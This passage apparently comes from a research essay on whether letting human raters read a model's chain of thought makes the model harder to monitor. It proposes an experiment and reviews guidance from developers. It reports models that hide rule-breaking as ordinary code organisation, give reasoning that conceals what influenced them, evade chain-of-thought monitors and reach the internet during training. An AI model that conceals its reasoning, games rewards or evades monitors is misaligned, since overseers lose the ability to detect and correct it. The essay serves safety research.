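4. Train copies of the same policy against each reward model, with several runs for each because single runs vary.
5. Compare the monitorability of the trained policies.

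If M is the average monitorability score, the effect of showing raters the reasoning is

M(raters saw the reasoning) − M(raters saw only outputs)

Both groups of policies learn from preferences about outputs, so ordinary spillover should affect both and largely cancel out when the groups are compared. Comparing a policy before and after training would mix spillover with the effect of showing raters the chains of thought.

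The intermediate results would show where the effect stops. If the two sets of labels are similar, the reasoning did not affect the raters' choices. If the labels differ but the reward models give similar scores, the outputs reflected too little of the reasoning. If the reward models' scores differ but the policies' reasoning is similar, the reward was too weak or the training too short.

Researchers would also need to count actual cheating, since a policy that cheats less might also trigger fewer alarms. They would need to account for length too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the model's lower monitorability to shorter chains of thought that often omit or weaken the evidence. The gap with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, narrows at longer lengths. If raters like short reasoning, showing it to them could make a policy harder to monitor by making it write less.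 That would still be an effect of the raters, so the experiment should report the difference both overall and between chains of equal length.

A null result would be hard to interpret without a further run in which the reward model is given the reasoning and trained on the preferences of raters who saw it. If the policy's reasoning doesn't change in that run either, the raters' preferences or the training were too weak to test for the effect. In the A/B example, this direct reward favours tidy reasoning about three times as strongly, so its effect should be easier to detect.

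The raters would be expensive, since reading both chains in each of 10,000 comparisons would take about 15,000 hours with chains of 15,000 tokens, or under 700 hours with chains of 500 words. Small open-weight models would keep the training affordable, but Korbak expects more spillover in small models, so a positive result might overstate the effect in larger ones. A sensible first experiment would use short chains and a high share of pairs in which the reasoning reveals something objectionable. It would test whether the effect is possible, and later experiments could measure its usual size.

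### The case for letting raters read the reasoning

Raters who see only outputs can reward a model for hiding its mistakes, as in the software installation example from Lang and colleagues. Reading the chain of thought may be the only way to tell whether a clean log is accurate or misleading. Evidence from automated monitors supports this, since monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those limited to actions and outputs, both in OpenAI's tests of Astra and in Baker and colleagues' earlier work on coding.

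Some safety researchers also think supervising the reasoning could be worth a loss of monitorability. Korbak and colleagues suggest that process supervision might help people oversee tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. They say a developer might reasonably choose it if it dramatically improved alignment and reduced monitorability only slightly. They warn that firmly committing to leave the chain of thought as it is could rule out better safety methods.

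These are good arguments for having someone read the reasoning, but weaker ones for showing it to people whose labels train a reward model that can't see it. Because it can't see the reasoning, such a model would also penalise clean logs from agents that did the work properly. A developer who wants to reward honest reasoning can do so more precisely with a grader that reads it, and will at least know which part of training put pressure on the reasoning.

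In either case, the developer loses the chain of thought as an independent check. Once raters' approval depends on the reasoning, a chain of thought with no visible problems may show only that the model has learned what raters like, and developers can't rule this out by reading more of the model's reasoning.

Having people other than the raters read the reasoning avoids most of this conflict. Raters judge only the outputs, while investigators and automated monitors read the reasoning and can stop a training run or block a release. OpenAI already monitors its training in roughly this way, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Probes first look for patterns in the model's internal activity, then reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and the system alerts people when it finds something serious.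 In September 2026, a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

The separation is imperfect because fixing the loopholes that investigators find can favour reasoning that doesn't mention them, as Korbak and colleagues warned. This pressure acts more slowly than a reward on every response, and the fix also removes a real opportunity to cheat. The two-verdict method has a similar weakness if reports of cheating end up in the preference data.

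When raters can't judge an output without more information, a developer can ask the model to put the evidence in its answer, such as the tests it ran or the sources it checked. The rater and the reward model both see this evidence, so the reward model can learn what the rater was responding to. The model may learn to write evidence that merely looks convincing, but developers can check a list of test results more easily than an account of the model's motives.

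### What developers' rules cover

Industry guidance mostly concerns training that acts on the reasoning directly. In its issue brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, recommends that developers prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice", all else being equal. It also declines to recommend publishing them, so that developers feel no outside pressure to tidy them up. It accepts that the benefits of process supervision might turn out to outweigh the drawbacks. The brief does not mention human raters. A developer could follow its advice and still show raters every chain of thought, because the resulting reward would apply only to outputs.

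Korbak and colleagues recognize that raters who see a model's reasoning can influence it, but their recommendations do not include hiding the reasoning from raters. They ask developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and deploy. Such tests might catch a large effect from raters, but they would not show that it came from letting raters see the reasoning.

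OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to write anything incriminating there. OpenAI restates its goal of preserving monitorability and says the results show a need for ways to audit alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought.

The system card gives some examples of what had changed. In coding tasks that the model could complete only by breaking a rule, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol was more open about bypassing the constraint. In a test with health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of that opinion. But Astra's actions and final answers were easier to monitor than Sol's, partly because its answers in some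 tests mentioned the relevant influence more often.

Raters who disliked blunt admissions might encourage euphemism, but its presence is weak evidence that they did. OpenAI says the wording isn't necessarily deliberate concealment, and Astra also seems to need less written reasoning than earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without a chain of thought, Astra could solve half the mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. It cautioned that Astra's figure may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

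Tomek Korbak, who now calls Astra one of "our" models, attributes the decline to a jump in intelligence. In a statement quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, he rules out architecture changes and "direct optimization pressure on CoT" as the cause. His statement does not address preferences that reach the reasoning through a reward model that does not see the CoT, since those would be indirect pressure. The same post quotes OpenAI's plan to look for training methods that encourage monitorability without giving models a reason to hide things, but does not specify what raters may see.

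On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases and was evaluating monitorability during training and before deployment.

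thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Hiding chains of thought from raters would do little about this if the main cause is that models need to write less down. Redwood Research similarly warns outside campaigners and company staff against focusing too much on accidental grading, since spillover and imitation of earlier models may matter more.

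Raters are still worth mentioning in a safety case because the relevant information is easy to disclose. A developer could state what share of its preference labels came from people who could read the reasoning, whether they saw the raw text or a summary, and how their choices compared with those of blind raters on the same pairs. It could do this without publishing the reasoning or revealing the size of a training run.
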